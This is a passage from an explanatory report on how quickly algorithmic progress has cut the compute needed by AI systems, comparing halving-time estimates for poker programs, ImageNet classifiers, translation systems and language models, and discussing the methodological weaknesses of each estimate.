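However, some of the gap reflects the rules of a competition. Baby Tartanian8's developers built it for the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, whose processing limit ruled out sophisticated search. They also had to compress a 16-terabyte strategy to fit a 200-gigabyte limit, so after the first betting round the program always took the same action in the same situation. A fairer baseline would be the older blueprint combined with the best search methods of 2015, which might have needed much less compute to reach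 the same strength.

It is also unclear whether the two programs are equally strong. Baby Tartanian8, the older program, beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, by 36 ± 12 mbb per hand, while Modicum beat it by only 11 ± 9. Baby Tartanian8 therefore looks stronger against Slumbot but weaker in the direct match. Poker results don't fit neatly on a single scale of strength such as Elo.

A program can also do better against another program despite being more exploitable. In limit hold'em, the Alberta group's 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its 2008 predecessor did, though its exploitability was far higher (441 mbb, against 235 for the group's best 2008 program). Brown and colleagues think Modicum is probably much less exploitable than Baby Tartanian8. If so, a comparison at equal exploitability would give an even larger gain.

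Modicum also depended on a method of estimating values that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as hand-crafted and needing to be rebuilt for each game. A version that used a small neural network instead lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10. The same two researchers led both projects, so Hernandez and Brown's warning about rates that depend on a single group applies here as much as to Dota 2.

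No other pair of programs in the compute table gives a better comparison. DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialise in two-player no-limit hold'em, but its developers never showed that it could beat the leading programs. Modicum needed less than a thousandth of DeepStack's core hours, but no result shows that the two are equally strong.

Pluribus used about 1,200 times fewer core hours than Carnegie Mellon reported for Libratus, which over two and a half years would give a halving time of about three months. But Pluribus played six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so they aimed only to beat strong humans. The two programs beat different professionals at different games, so their results don't represent the same level of performance.

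### Programs since 2020

Many later programs have played Slumbot, which gives them a common opponent. Computing Slumbot's strategy took about 250,000 core hours, according to Brown and colleagues.

| Program | Margin over Slumbot (mbb per hand) | Stated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaHoldem | 111 ± 16 | 580 GPU hours |
| PokerGPT (2024) | 158 ± 49 | 9.5 GPU hours |
| GTO Wizard AI (match in 2022) | 194 ± 41 | Hundreds of millions of hands |
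| VRPO (May 2026) | 33 ± 19 | 252 GPU hours |
| MMPO (September 2026) | 28 | 4 days |

The figures for AlphaHoldem come from *PokerGPT* (2024), which presents the drop from AlphaHoldem's 580 GPU hours to PokerGPT's 9.5 as a gain in training efficiency. That would be a 61-fold saving, but the 9.5 hours cover only the adaptation of an existing language model to poker and omit the far larger computation that produced that model. The margin of error is also wide, so it is uncertain whether PokerGPT is the stronger player.

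VRPO uses reinforcement learning in self-play, without CFR. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it for 63 hours on four GPUs. VRPO beat a 2022 version of Slumbot without searching during play, so this comparison avoids the main problem with Modicum's. VRPO appears to need about a thousandth of Slumbot's training compute, but that figure compares GPU hours with core hours, and a GPU does far more arithmetic per hour than a core. If one GPU does the work of about 1,000 cores, which is plausible at full speed, the two programs needed about the same number of operations, and the difference comes entirely from hardware.

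VRPO does not clearly improve on AlphaHoldem either, since it used less than half the GPU hours but won by a much smaller margin. Fan and Farina had a different goal, which was a program that could learn without a restricted set of bet sizes chosen in advance. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions* (2026) introduces MMPO, which also learns its own bet sizes. MMPO trained for four days, but that figure cannot be converted into compute without knowing the hardware.

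GTO Wizard AI has the largest margin, but *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes its training in hands played, which measures samples, not compute. GTO Wizard AI also calculates its strategy during play, as does ReBeL. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) reports that ReBeL averaged under two seconds per hand.

Compute during play still matters for the newest CFR programs, because a program's strength depends directly on how many rounds of CFR it can finish in the few seconds available for a decision (Li and Huang, 2026, *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*). Li and Huang's method fits in more rounds by dividing the work among processors. This makes a program stronger within the same time limit, but it does not reduce the number of operations each round needs, so it would not shorten a halving time for compute.

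## Image classification on ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image classification is the best supported in their comparison because it covers seven years and networks from many research groups, while the Dota 2 estimate covers two months of work at one company. The image classification estimate starts with AlexNet, which set off the current wave of interest in neural networks when it appeared in 2012.

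### Matching AlexNet

A classifier's top-5 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the correct label is among its five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet, which reached 79.1%, and made that their target. They trained 14 newer networks from open-source code and noted when each reached the target. The developers of a fifteenth network, EfficientNet, supplied its figures.

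Training compute is calculated here as the operations needed to run the network on one image, multiplied by the 1.28 million training images and by the number of epochs, or passes through them. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, a 44-fold fall in training compute. Adjusting a network during training takes about twice as many operations as running it, so the full totals are about three times as large, but this factor is the same for every network and cancels out.

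The table lists the networks that held the record. Its dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of the most efficient systems.

| Network | Date | Epochs | Billion operations per image | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
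| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 times | 5.5 times | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 times | 2.0 times | 44 times |

The source of the savings changed over time. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but reached the target accuracy in a fraction of the epochs. ShuffleNet needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet but less compute in total, because each epoch took so much less. Some newer networks saved no compute at this level of accuracy. VGG-11, for example, used 38% more than AlexNet to reach the target, though its final accuracy was higher.

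A 44-fold gain is 5.5 halvings. Over the 84 months from AlexNet to EfficientNet, that gives a halving time of 15.4 months, slightly shorter than the published 16. The difference is probably because Hernandez and Brown fitted a line through all the records, since a least-squares line through the six points gives 15.8 months. The dates span seven years, but their summary table lists six, which would imply a halving time of 13 months.

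### Where the savings came from

Hernandez and Brown did not systematically measure how much each new technique contributed, so their account of the causes relies mostly on indirect evidence. They credit sparsity, the omission of many of the connections between a network's units, with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers during training, also contributed. Its inventors reported a 14-fold cut in the operations needed to match the accuracy of a network called Inception. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet also have residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

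EfficientNet's design came from an automated search, and the network was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet v2. The 44-fold figure excludes the compute used for the search.

Part of the gain came from choosing a network of the right size. ResNet-50, a popular network from 2015, is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown made it shallower and narrower and gave it smaller images, it reached that accuracy with 2.1 times less compute.

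### How much the 44-fold figure depends on training choices

AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold. The halving time would have been 17 months, so the stopping point affects the halving time much less than the total gain.

The learning rate schedule matters more. The learning rate controls how far each update changes the network, and developers usually lower it during training. The standard schedule cut it tenfold at fixed points, and many of the newer networks reached the target at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced these sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This barely affected final accuracy, but it often increased the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

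The next table shows what the halving time would be without these gains. It ends the series with ShuffleNet v2, because EfficientNet's figures came from its own developers.

| Assumption | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to EfficientNet, as published | 44 times | 15 months |
| The same, with AlexNet stopped at 62 epochs | 30 times | 17 months |
| AlexNet to ShuffleNet v2, as published | 25 times | 16 months |
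| The same, if smoothing doubled the gain | 12.5 times | 20 months |
| The same, if smoothing quadrupled the gain | 6.25 times | 28 months |

The adjustment seems fair because developers had tuned the newer networks for their final accuracy, and the original schedule would have penalised them for being slow to reach a target they weren't tuned for. But it means that one setting, chosen in 2020, can determine whether the estimated improvement in image classification is faster or slower than Moore's law.

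The target is also based on a copy of AlexNet that scored about four points below the 83.0% reported in the original AlexNet paper, although part of that gap may come from a different way of testing.

### A higher target and the cost in dollars

To see whether the rate depends on the target, Hernandez and Brown repeated the calculation for ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. A larger version of EfficientNet reached that accuracy with a tenth of the compute, and they give the halving time as 17 months. They were surprised that it was so close to 16 months.

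The 17-month figure doesn't follow from their numbers, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. A tenfold gain over the four years they list gives a halving time of 14 months. Their calculation of inference compute uses three and a half years for the same two networks, which would give 13 months. The gain is also uncertain, because the compute figures in OpenAI's public list differ by a factor of 23, not 10. Depending on which gain and period are right, the halving time is 9 to 14 months, so the higher target probably gives a somewhat faster rate than AlexNet's.

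The dollar cost of training fell much faster. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* was a contest to train a classifier to at least 93% top-5 accuracy as quickly or cheaply as possible. Stanford DAWN's own first entry cost $2,323.39 in October 2017, and a Google entry cost $12.60 in September 2018. That is a 184-fold fall in 11 months, or a halving every month and a half. (Hernandez and Brown mistakenly date the Google entry to 2017.) By March 2020 the record was $7.43, which makes the halving time over the whole period three and a half months.

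Very little of this was algorithmic progress in the sense of needing fewer operations. The starting point was expensive. Stanford DAWN trained a network with about three times as many layers as ResNet-50, and a second entry from the same month cost less than half as much. Later entrants used newer chips and made better use of them. Google's cost for training ResNet-50 on what the contest lists as the same type of machine fell from $82.07 to $12.60 within six months in 2018, because training became 4.5 times as fast and the hourly price fell by about 30%.

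### Is 44 too low?

Hernandez and Brown think their figure underestimates progress. Only AlexNet was tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and tuning the other models for it could only have increased the gain. Their copy of AlexNet also started from better initial weights than the original, which was therefore probably less efficient. They add that they did not count the benefits of lower-precision arithmetic or fuller use of GPUs. These speed up the operations without reducing their number, so a halving time for compute should leave them out.

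Their most important argument is that new capabilities such as AlexNet could represent efficiency gains of 100-fold or more. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling up an older method to do so might have taken an enormous amount of compute. Nobody has measured this, but the series starts with AlexNet and so leaves out any gain AlexNet itself made, just as the Go series leaves out AlphaGo's.

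The compute needed to run a classifier fell at about the same rate. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less inference compute after five years, a halving time of 15 months. The ShuffleNet in the training series uses only 5.5 times fewer operations per image than AlexNet, so the 18-fold figure presumably refers to a smaller version.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model

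Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to the published accuracy, compute and training data of about a hundred classifiers, without training any networks themselves. They took at most three models from each paper. They also excluded re-implementations, which may benefit from newer software, and networks designed by automated search, which may scale differently. Excluding networks designed by automated search should rule out EfficientNet, the last record in the 2020 series.

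Their equation for accuracy is

*P* = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)

Here *P* is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's single best guess is correct. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *C* represents effective compute and *D* effective data. With the fitted values filled in, they are

*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × *t* + 0.154 × ln(compute)

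*D* = 1.783 + 0.019 × *t* + 0.063 × ln(data)

where *t* is the number of years since 2012, and compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, *t* and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%.

Because the model multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either compute or data can limit accuracy. In this model, a 2012 algorithm trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images cannot exceed 86% accuracy, however much compute it uses.

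Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the coefficients to the published accuracies, with a penalty for values far from zero. They added the penalty because they had too few models to estimate the effect of data precisely. Without it, about 5% of their trial fits gave unrealistic results.

In the equation for *C*, one year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159, and doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of progress has the same effect as about 1.5 doublings of compute, so the halving time is 8 months.

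The published halving time of 9 months is an average over many fits. Erdil and Besiroglu used bootstrapping, which refits the equation to random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. The mean was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months, so compute requirements could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 10 per year. The central estimate is more than twice as fast as Moore's law, but the slow end of the interval is slightly slower. The ends of the interval are imprecise because the paper mentions only 100 refits, and only about five of those fall outside it.

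Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress because most of the models in their dataset date from later years, which left too little data to estimate each year's rate separately. They warn that their result does not show that progress was constant.

### Why 9 months and not 16

The two estimates are consistent, because 16 months lies well within the interval, as Epoch AI notes in its summary of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu still offer explanations for the gap, mainly that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target and that easy targets make algorithmic progress look slow. They used their model to calculate the halving time for different targets.

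| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

These figures support the general point, but the choice of target can't explain the gap. The halving time falls sharply only at the highest target, which is above the limit for a 2012 algorithm trained on ImageNet alone. AlexNet's accuracy of about 63% is near the top of the table, where the model gives a halving time of between 7 and 8 months. Hernandez and Brown measured 16 months at almost the same accuracy.

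Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that their method captures improvements in the software libraries that run networks on GPUs, while networks retrained in 2020 all benefited from the same modern libraries. This can explain at most part of the gap. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and faster libraries don't change that count. Faster libraries affect the statistical model only where it estimates compute from training time. For those classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu multiplied GPU time by the chip's peak speed and often assumed that training used 30% of that speed. If better libraries raised actual use to 45%, a newer network would finish sooner and appear to need a third less compute than it did.

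The more likely explanation is that the studies used different evidence. Hernandez and Brown tracked the best networks at one low accuracy target, mostly using code they ran themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu compared finished networks across a wide range of accuracies, so they had to separate the effect of a later date from that of a larger compute budget. They could do this only roughly with about a hundred models, and their interval is therefore wide.

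Using finished networks does have one advantage, which is that it captures gains from designs that work well only at large scale. A test at AlexNet's scale would miss those gains. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern techniques more than halved its error rate without extra data or compute, but a miniature vision transformer, a newer kind of network, performed poorly with the same small compute budget.

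### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same equation to estimate how much of the rise in accuracy came from algorithms, compute and data. But each factor's contribution depends on what has already changed. For example, if algorithms advance by five years and compute grows 100-fold, with the same training images, the model predicts that accuracy rises from 60.7% to 79.5%. Better algorithms add 12.5 percentage points if they come first, but 8.3 if they come after the extra compute.

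Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the example, algorithms account for 10.4 points, or 55% of the gain, and compute accounts for the other 45%. With data as a third factor, there are six possible orders.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
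| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Overall, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the gains in accuracy to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to data. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and scale more in the later ones. These shares alone do not give a halving time. A field could have a short halving time and still get most of its gains from scale if compute grew even faster.

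The model also separates algorithmic progress that raises *C* over time, which has the same effect as more compute, from progress that raises *D*, which has the same effect as more training images. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, compute-saving progress accounts for 59.7 percentage points of the credit and data-saving progress for 5.2, so compute-saving progress makes up 92% of the algorithmic share. For the later steps it makes up around 80%, which is why Epoch AI describes it as over 75% in general.

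This split is less certain than the percentages make it look. The coefficient for data-saving progress is 0.019 a year, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so the data are compatible with no such progress or with much more than the estimate. Many of the best-known networks trained on the same 1.28 million images, which leaves little variation in dataset size from which to estimate the coefficient.

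The result is also compatible with the record table, where EfficientNet's biggest saving came from needing 22 times fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown call this data efficiency, but epochs are repeated passes over the same photographs, so cutting them saves compute without reducing the number of photographs needed. In the later study, data means the number of different images, and fewer passes count as a saving in compute.

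### Measurements since 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time for ImageNet appears to be the newest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still quotes the 44-fold fall and the 16-month halving time, and Tadepalli (October 2026) uses the 9-month figure. OpenAI invited researchers to submit new records to its public list, but it last updated the list in June 2020, and EfficientNet is still the latest entry.

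Training contests have moved away from ImageNet classification. Stanford DAWN stopped accepting entries in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark it had helped to create. MLCommons' *Reference implementations of training benchmarks* lists ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the MLPerf round of May 2024 but not in the next one. NVIDIA (2026) reports record times for seven MLPerf tasks in June 2026, none of which is image classification. MLPerf results would not give a halving time for compute anyway, because entrants can use more and faster chips each year.

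AlgoPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, comes closer to isolating the effect of algorithms. It fixes the hardware, the network and the target accuracy, and lets entrants change only the training algorithm, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner was about 28% faster than the baseline on average across eight tasks. The gain was larger for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where the winner used 43% of the allowed time and the baseline 91%, a 2.1-fold difference. But for ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it needed 97% of the allowed time.

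The AlgoPerf results can't extend the series that starts in 2012. AlgoPerf compares modern methods with a modern, carefully tuned baseline, so the 2.1-fold gain has no clear starting date. It also measures training time rather than compute, and it excludes new network designs, which produced much of the compute saving between AlexNet and EfficientNet.

The next round offers little evidence of rapid progress in training algorithms. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tested 13 entries that had to use the same settings for all nine tasks, apart from the number of examples per update. The second-place entry was effectively a well-tuned version of AdamW, a method from 2019. The ranking also depended on the targets. Muon, a newer method, came sixth at the official targets but first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made them 12% easier.

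## Machine translation and text prediction

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown also estimated two halving times for machine translation, 6 months and 4 months. Both are far shorter than their 16 months for image classification, and the 4-month estimate equals their figure for Go. If these estimates are sound, fast progress is not limited to games. But each comes from one pair of systems, as do the figures for Go and Dota 2.

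### Two pairs of translation systems

Both pairs end with the Transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in June 2017. Earlier neural translation systems mostly used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A Transformer compares the words in a passage directly and learns which of them matter for each prediction. Nearly all large language models now use this design or a variant of it.

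The older systems are Seq2Seq, an LSTM from 2014, and GNMT, Google's neural translation system from 2016. The task was English-to-French translation on WMT-14, a standard test. Hernandez and Brown took each system's total training compute from earlier publications. The Transformer's developers told them how far through training it had matched the older systems' performance.

| Older system | Its training compute (operations) | Transformer's full training run | Share of that run needed | Gain | Period | Halving time |
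|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ (smaller version) | about 20% | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (larger version) | about 68% | 9 times | 1 year | 4 months |

The first gain is 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 61, which is 5.9 halvings in three years. Because the gain is so large, modest errors in the inputs barely change the halving time. It would be 5.7 months if the Transformer had caught up after 15% of its run instead of 20%, and 6.4 months if it had caught up after 25%.

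The second estimate is weaker. It is based on a twelve-month gap between the papers on GNMT and the Transformer, but they appeared nine months apart, which would shorten the halving time to under three months. Hernandez and Brown also describe the 68% as the point where the smaller Transformer reached Seq2Seq's level. That is probably a copying error, since the calculation uses the larger Transformer and GNMT.

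The two estimates are not independent, because both measure the arrival of the Transformer. Hernandez and Brown treat translation as the work of a large community, unlike Go and Dota 2, yet all three translation systems came from Google. Ending a series at a breakthrough also makes progress look fast. If translation had become no more efficient in the five years after 2017, the same 61-fold gain spread over eight years would give a halving time of 16 months, the same as the published figure for images.

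### One equation for 231 language models

Ho and colleagues chose next-word prediction, a task with a much longer record. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

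Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are collections of Wikipedia articles, and an older collection called Penn Treebank. Only 231 models had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text that the method needs. To stop a few papers from dominating, they then kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight powers of ten.

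Like the ImageNet model of Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the co-authors, the equation includes the date. With *N* parameters, an amount *D* of training text and *t* years of progress, the loss is

*L* = (*A* / *N*^α) × e^(−*at*) + (*B* / *D*^β) × e^(−*bt*)

The rates *a* and *b* measure how quickly better methods reduce each term when *N* and *D* stay the same.

To turn these rates into halving times, we ask how long progress takes to do the work of a doubling. Doubling *N* multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), and waiting for a time *T*<sub>N</sub> multiplies it by e^(−*aT*<sub>N</sub>). The two are equal when

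*T*<sub>N</sub> = α × ln 2 / *a*

Suppose that doubling the parameters cuts the first term by 5% and a year of research cuts it by 10%. A year of research then has about the same effect as two doublings, so the effective number of parameters doubles in just under six months. The same calculation gives a doubling time for data, and the two rates add up to the rate for compute.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting each version to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing one. Their preferred version, model 7, lets *A* and *B* differ between the three tests but assumes the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. Another version predicted slightly better, with an error of 0.0485 against 0.0486, but it needed two more parameters and gave a separate rate for each test. Nearly all versions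 omitted the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Including it made little difference to the halving time.

The preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress had changed by fitting separate rates before and after a cutoff year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but other cutoffs showed only slight differences, so they did not conclude that progress had sped up.

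Three of the versions treated the exponents α and β differently, two of them by letting the exponents change over time. In those two, better methods can make loss fall faster as models grow, instead of saving the same proportion of compute at every size. The three versions typically explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in the held-out results, compared with about 91% for model 7. That difference is too small to show that the savings were independent of scale.

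Ho and colleagues were wary of extending the trend. Their rate implies that by 2023 a model needed about 22,000 times less compute than in 2014 for the same performance, but their data show no gain as large as 10,000 times. They expected some newer methods to help little or not at all in very small models, and did not claim that a tiny model trained with every modern technique could match a huge one.

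### Corrections to the 8-month figure

Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the code. In its February 2026 essay, Epoch AI reports that the bug did not change the numbers much, but that an updated data set made the interval much wider. The central estimate is still a threefold fall in required compute each year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, or halving times from about 20 months to 2 months.

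The new interval differs from the original mostly at the fast end. The original already went as low as a yearly factor of 1.8, but its upper limit was about 6, a tenth of the new one. The new interval includes both the 16-month estimate for ImageNet and the 4-month estimate for Go, so we can't tell from this evidence whether language models improved faster or slower than either.

Even the wider interval does not account for the selection bias Whitfill described. Ho, who wrote the essay, calls Whitfill's argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his paper's estimate. A rate nine times slower would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to six years.

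The equation also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. It attributes most of the algorithmic gain to more efficient use of data. For the step from a 2012 network to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, it attributes 16.8% of the drop in perplexity to data efficiency and 2.1% to parameter efficiency. Ho found that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this split, but that the halving time for compute was more stable.

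### Rebuilding old networks at small scale

Hernandez and Brown had also suggested that, when gains are too expensive to observe, researchers could measure how an older method improves with compute, then extrapolate to find how much it would need to reach modern performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does this for language models. Neil Thompson, one of its authors, had also worked on the 8-month estimate.

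Their first experiments used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200).

| Newer component | What it does | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network instead of after it | Keeps the signals between layers in a stable range | 1.87 times |
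| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the network's weights during training | 1.87 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning rate schedules | Control how the size of the updates changes during training | under 1.05 times |

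These savings do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that reversed four of the changes and kept only AdamW. If the separate savings multiplied, it would have needed 3.43 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suggest that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so an old part does more damage there than in its original network. Combining the gains from separate papers would therefore exaggerate progress.

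Replacing an LSTM with the modern Transformer cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 6.3. Even with generous allowances for techniques they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

They then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each kind of network, they fitted a curve through the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 times at about 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at about 3 × 10¹⁶, where the loss was 4.4. The modern and retro Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate, as did Transformers trained with and without AdamW.

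Gundlach and colleagues contrast their small-scale result with a 60-fold gain from the Transformer, which they attribute to Ho and colleagues. That figure seems to be the 61-fold translation estimate, which Ho and colleagues only cite. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, so the two studies roughly agree about small models. They disagree about large ones. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the gain rises only from 6.6 times at 10²² operations to 7.2 times at 10²⁵, whereas the gain reaches the hundreds if the trend in the MIT experiments continues.

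### Why there is no single halving time

A graph of loss against training compute can show how much less compute a newer method needs than an older one. Compute runs along the horizontal axis, where each step to the right means ten times as much. Each method gives a line that slopes down to the right, because more compute lowers the loss. The newer method's line lies to the left because it needs less compute to reach the same loss. The horizontal distance between the lines at a particular loss gives the newer method's gain, with equal distances representing equal factors.

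If the sloping lines are parallel, the horizontal distance between them is the same at every height, so the newer method has a single gain and a single halving time. Model 7 has the assumption of parallel lines built in, because a year of progress multiplies the effective parameters and data by the same factors for every model.

If the newer line is steeper, the distance between the lines grows towards the bottom of the graph, so the gain and the halving time both depend on the loss. The next table compares language modelling methods of 2017 and 2025 at four scales. The gains in the last two rows come from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 follow-up that uses the MIT figures.

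| Training compute of the newer model | Gain over an LSTM | Halving time over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations | 6.3 times | 36 months |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26 times | 20 months |
| 10¹⁸ | 155 times | 13 months |
| 2 × 10²³ | 21,400 times | 7 months |

Gundlach and colleagues measured the first two gains and extrapolated the others, which also include a few techniques missing from the first two rows. Still, most of the range comes from the scale of the comparison. Compute requirements halved every two or three years for small models and about every seven months for very large ones. Chess engines show a similar dependence on scale.

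A steeper line also makes efficiency appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a laboratory adopts the Transformer and then only trains larger versions of it, increasing its compute 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate. The gap between the Transformer's line and the LSTM's widens as compute increases, so each new model shows a larger gain over LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this gain would grow by about 63% a year, which is a halving time of 17 months. Measured against the first Transformer, the laboratory's algorithmic progress would be zero.

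*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, concludes from this that the 8-month halving time is "mostly a weird artifact" of the method. That goes too far if the question is how much compute better methods save at each year's typical scale, because matching the performance of a large modern model with an LSTM would take far more compute, if it could be done at all. But the essay is right that the halving time doesn't measure how quickly researchers find new methods, or how much those methods help on a fixed compute budget.

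### Extrapolating to 10²³ operations

The second change that depends strongly on scale is in how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended using most of any increase to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, their rule was to train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase.

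Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss was correct, calculated the loss a developer would get by following the OpenAI rule, and then found the smallest budget that could reach the same loss. The two rules nearly agree around 10²⁰ operations, where the calculated gain is about 1.2 times. By 10²³ operations, it is about 7 times. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their day.

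Of the 21,400-fold total gain in efficiency in 2025, switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the correction to the budget a factor of nearly 10. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the logarithm of the total gain to these two changes, and the logarithm is the right measure for counting halvings. All the other changes together multiply efficiency by about 2.5.

The estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 6,930 times, or 2.23 times a year, which is a halving time of about 10 months. The 7-month figure in the previous table comes from the same extrapolation, but its period starts in 2017, just before the largest gain, and ends in 2025, when models were bigger.

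The MIT paper's halving time of 10 months is close to the 8 months found by Ho and colleagues, but the totals differ by more than the 3.2 times the paper reports. The paper compares its own total for eleven years with a 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated for nine. At one halving every 8 months, eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000 times, so the gap is closer to a factor of 13. Epoch AI doubts that the two estimates can be compared cleanly, because only one of them allows for the effect of scale.

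### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI objects that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the conclusion about 10²³ extends the fitted lines by five powers of ten. The gap is even larger for LSTMs, whose training runs stayed below 10¹⁷. The slopes might change with scale, and nobody is likely to train an LSTM large enough to check. Epoch AI adds that the project had little compute. According to the paper, the final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards.

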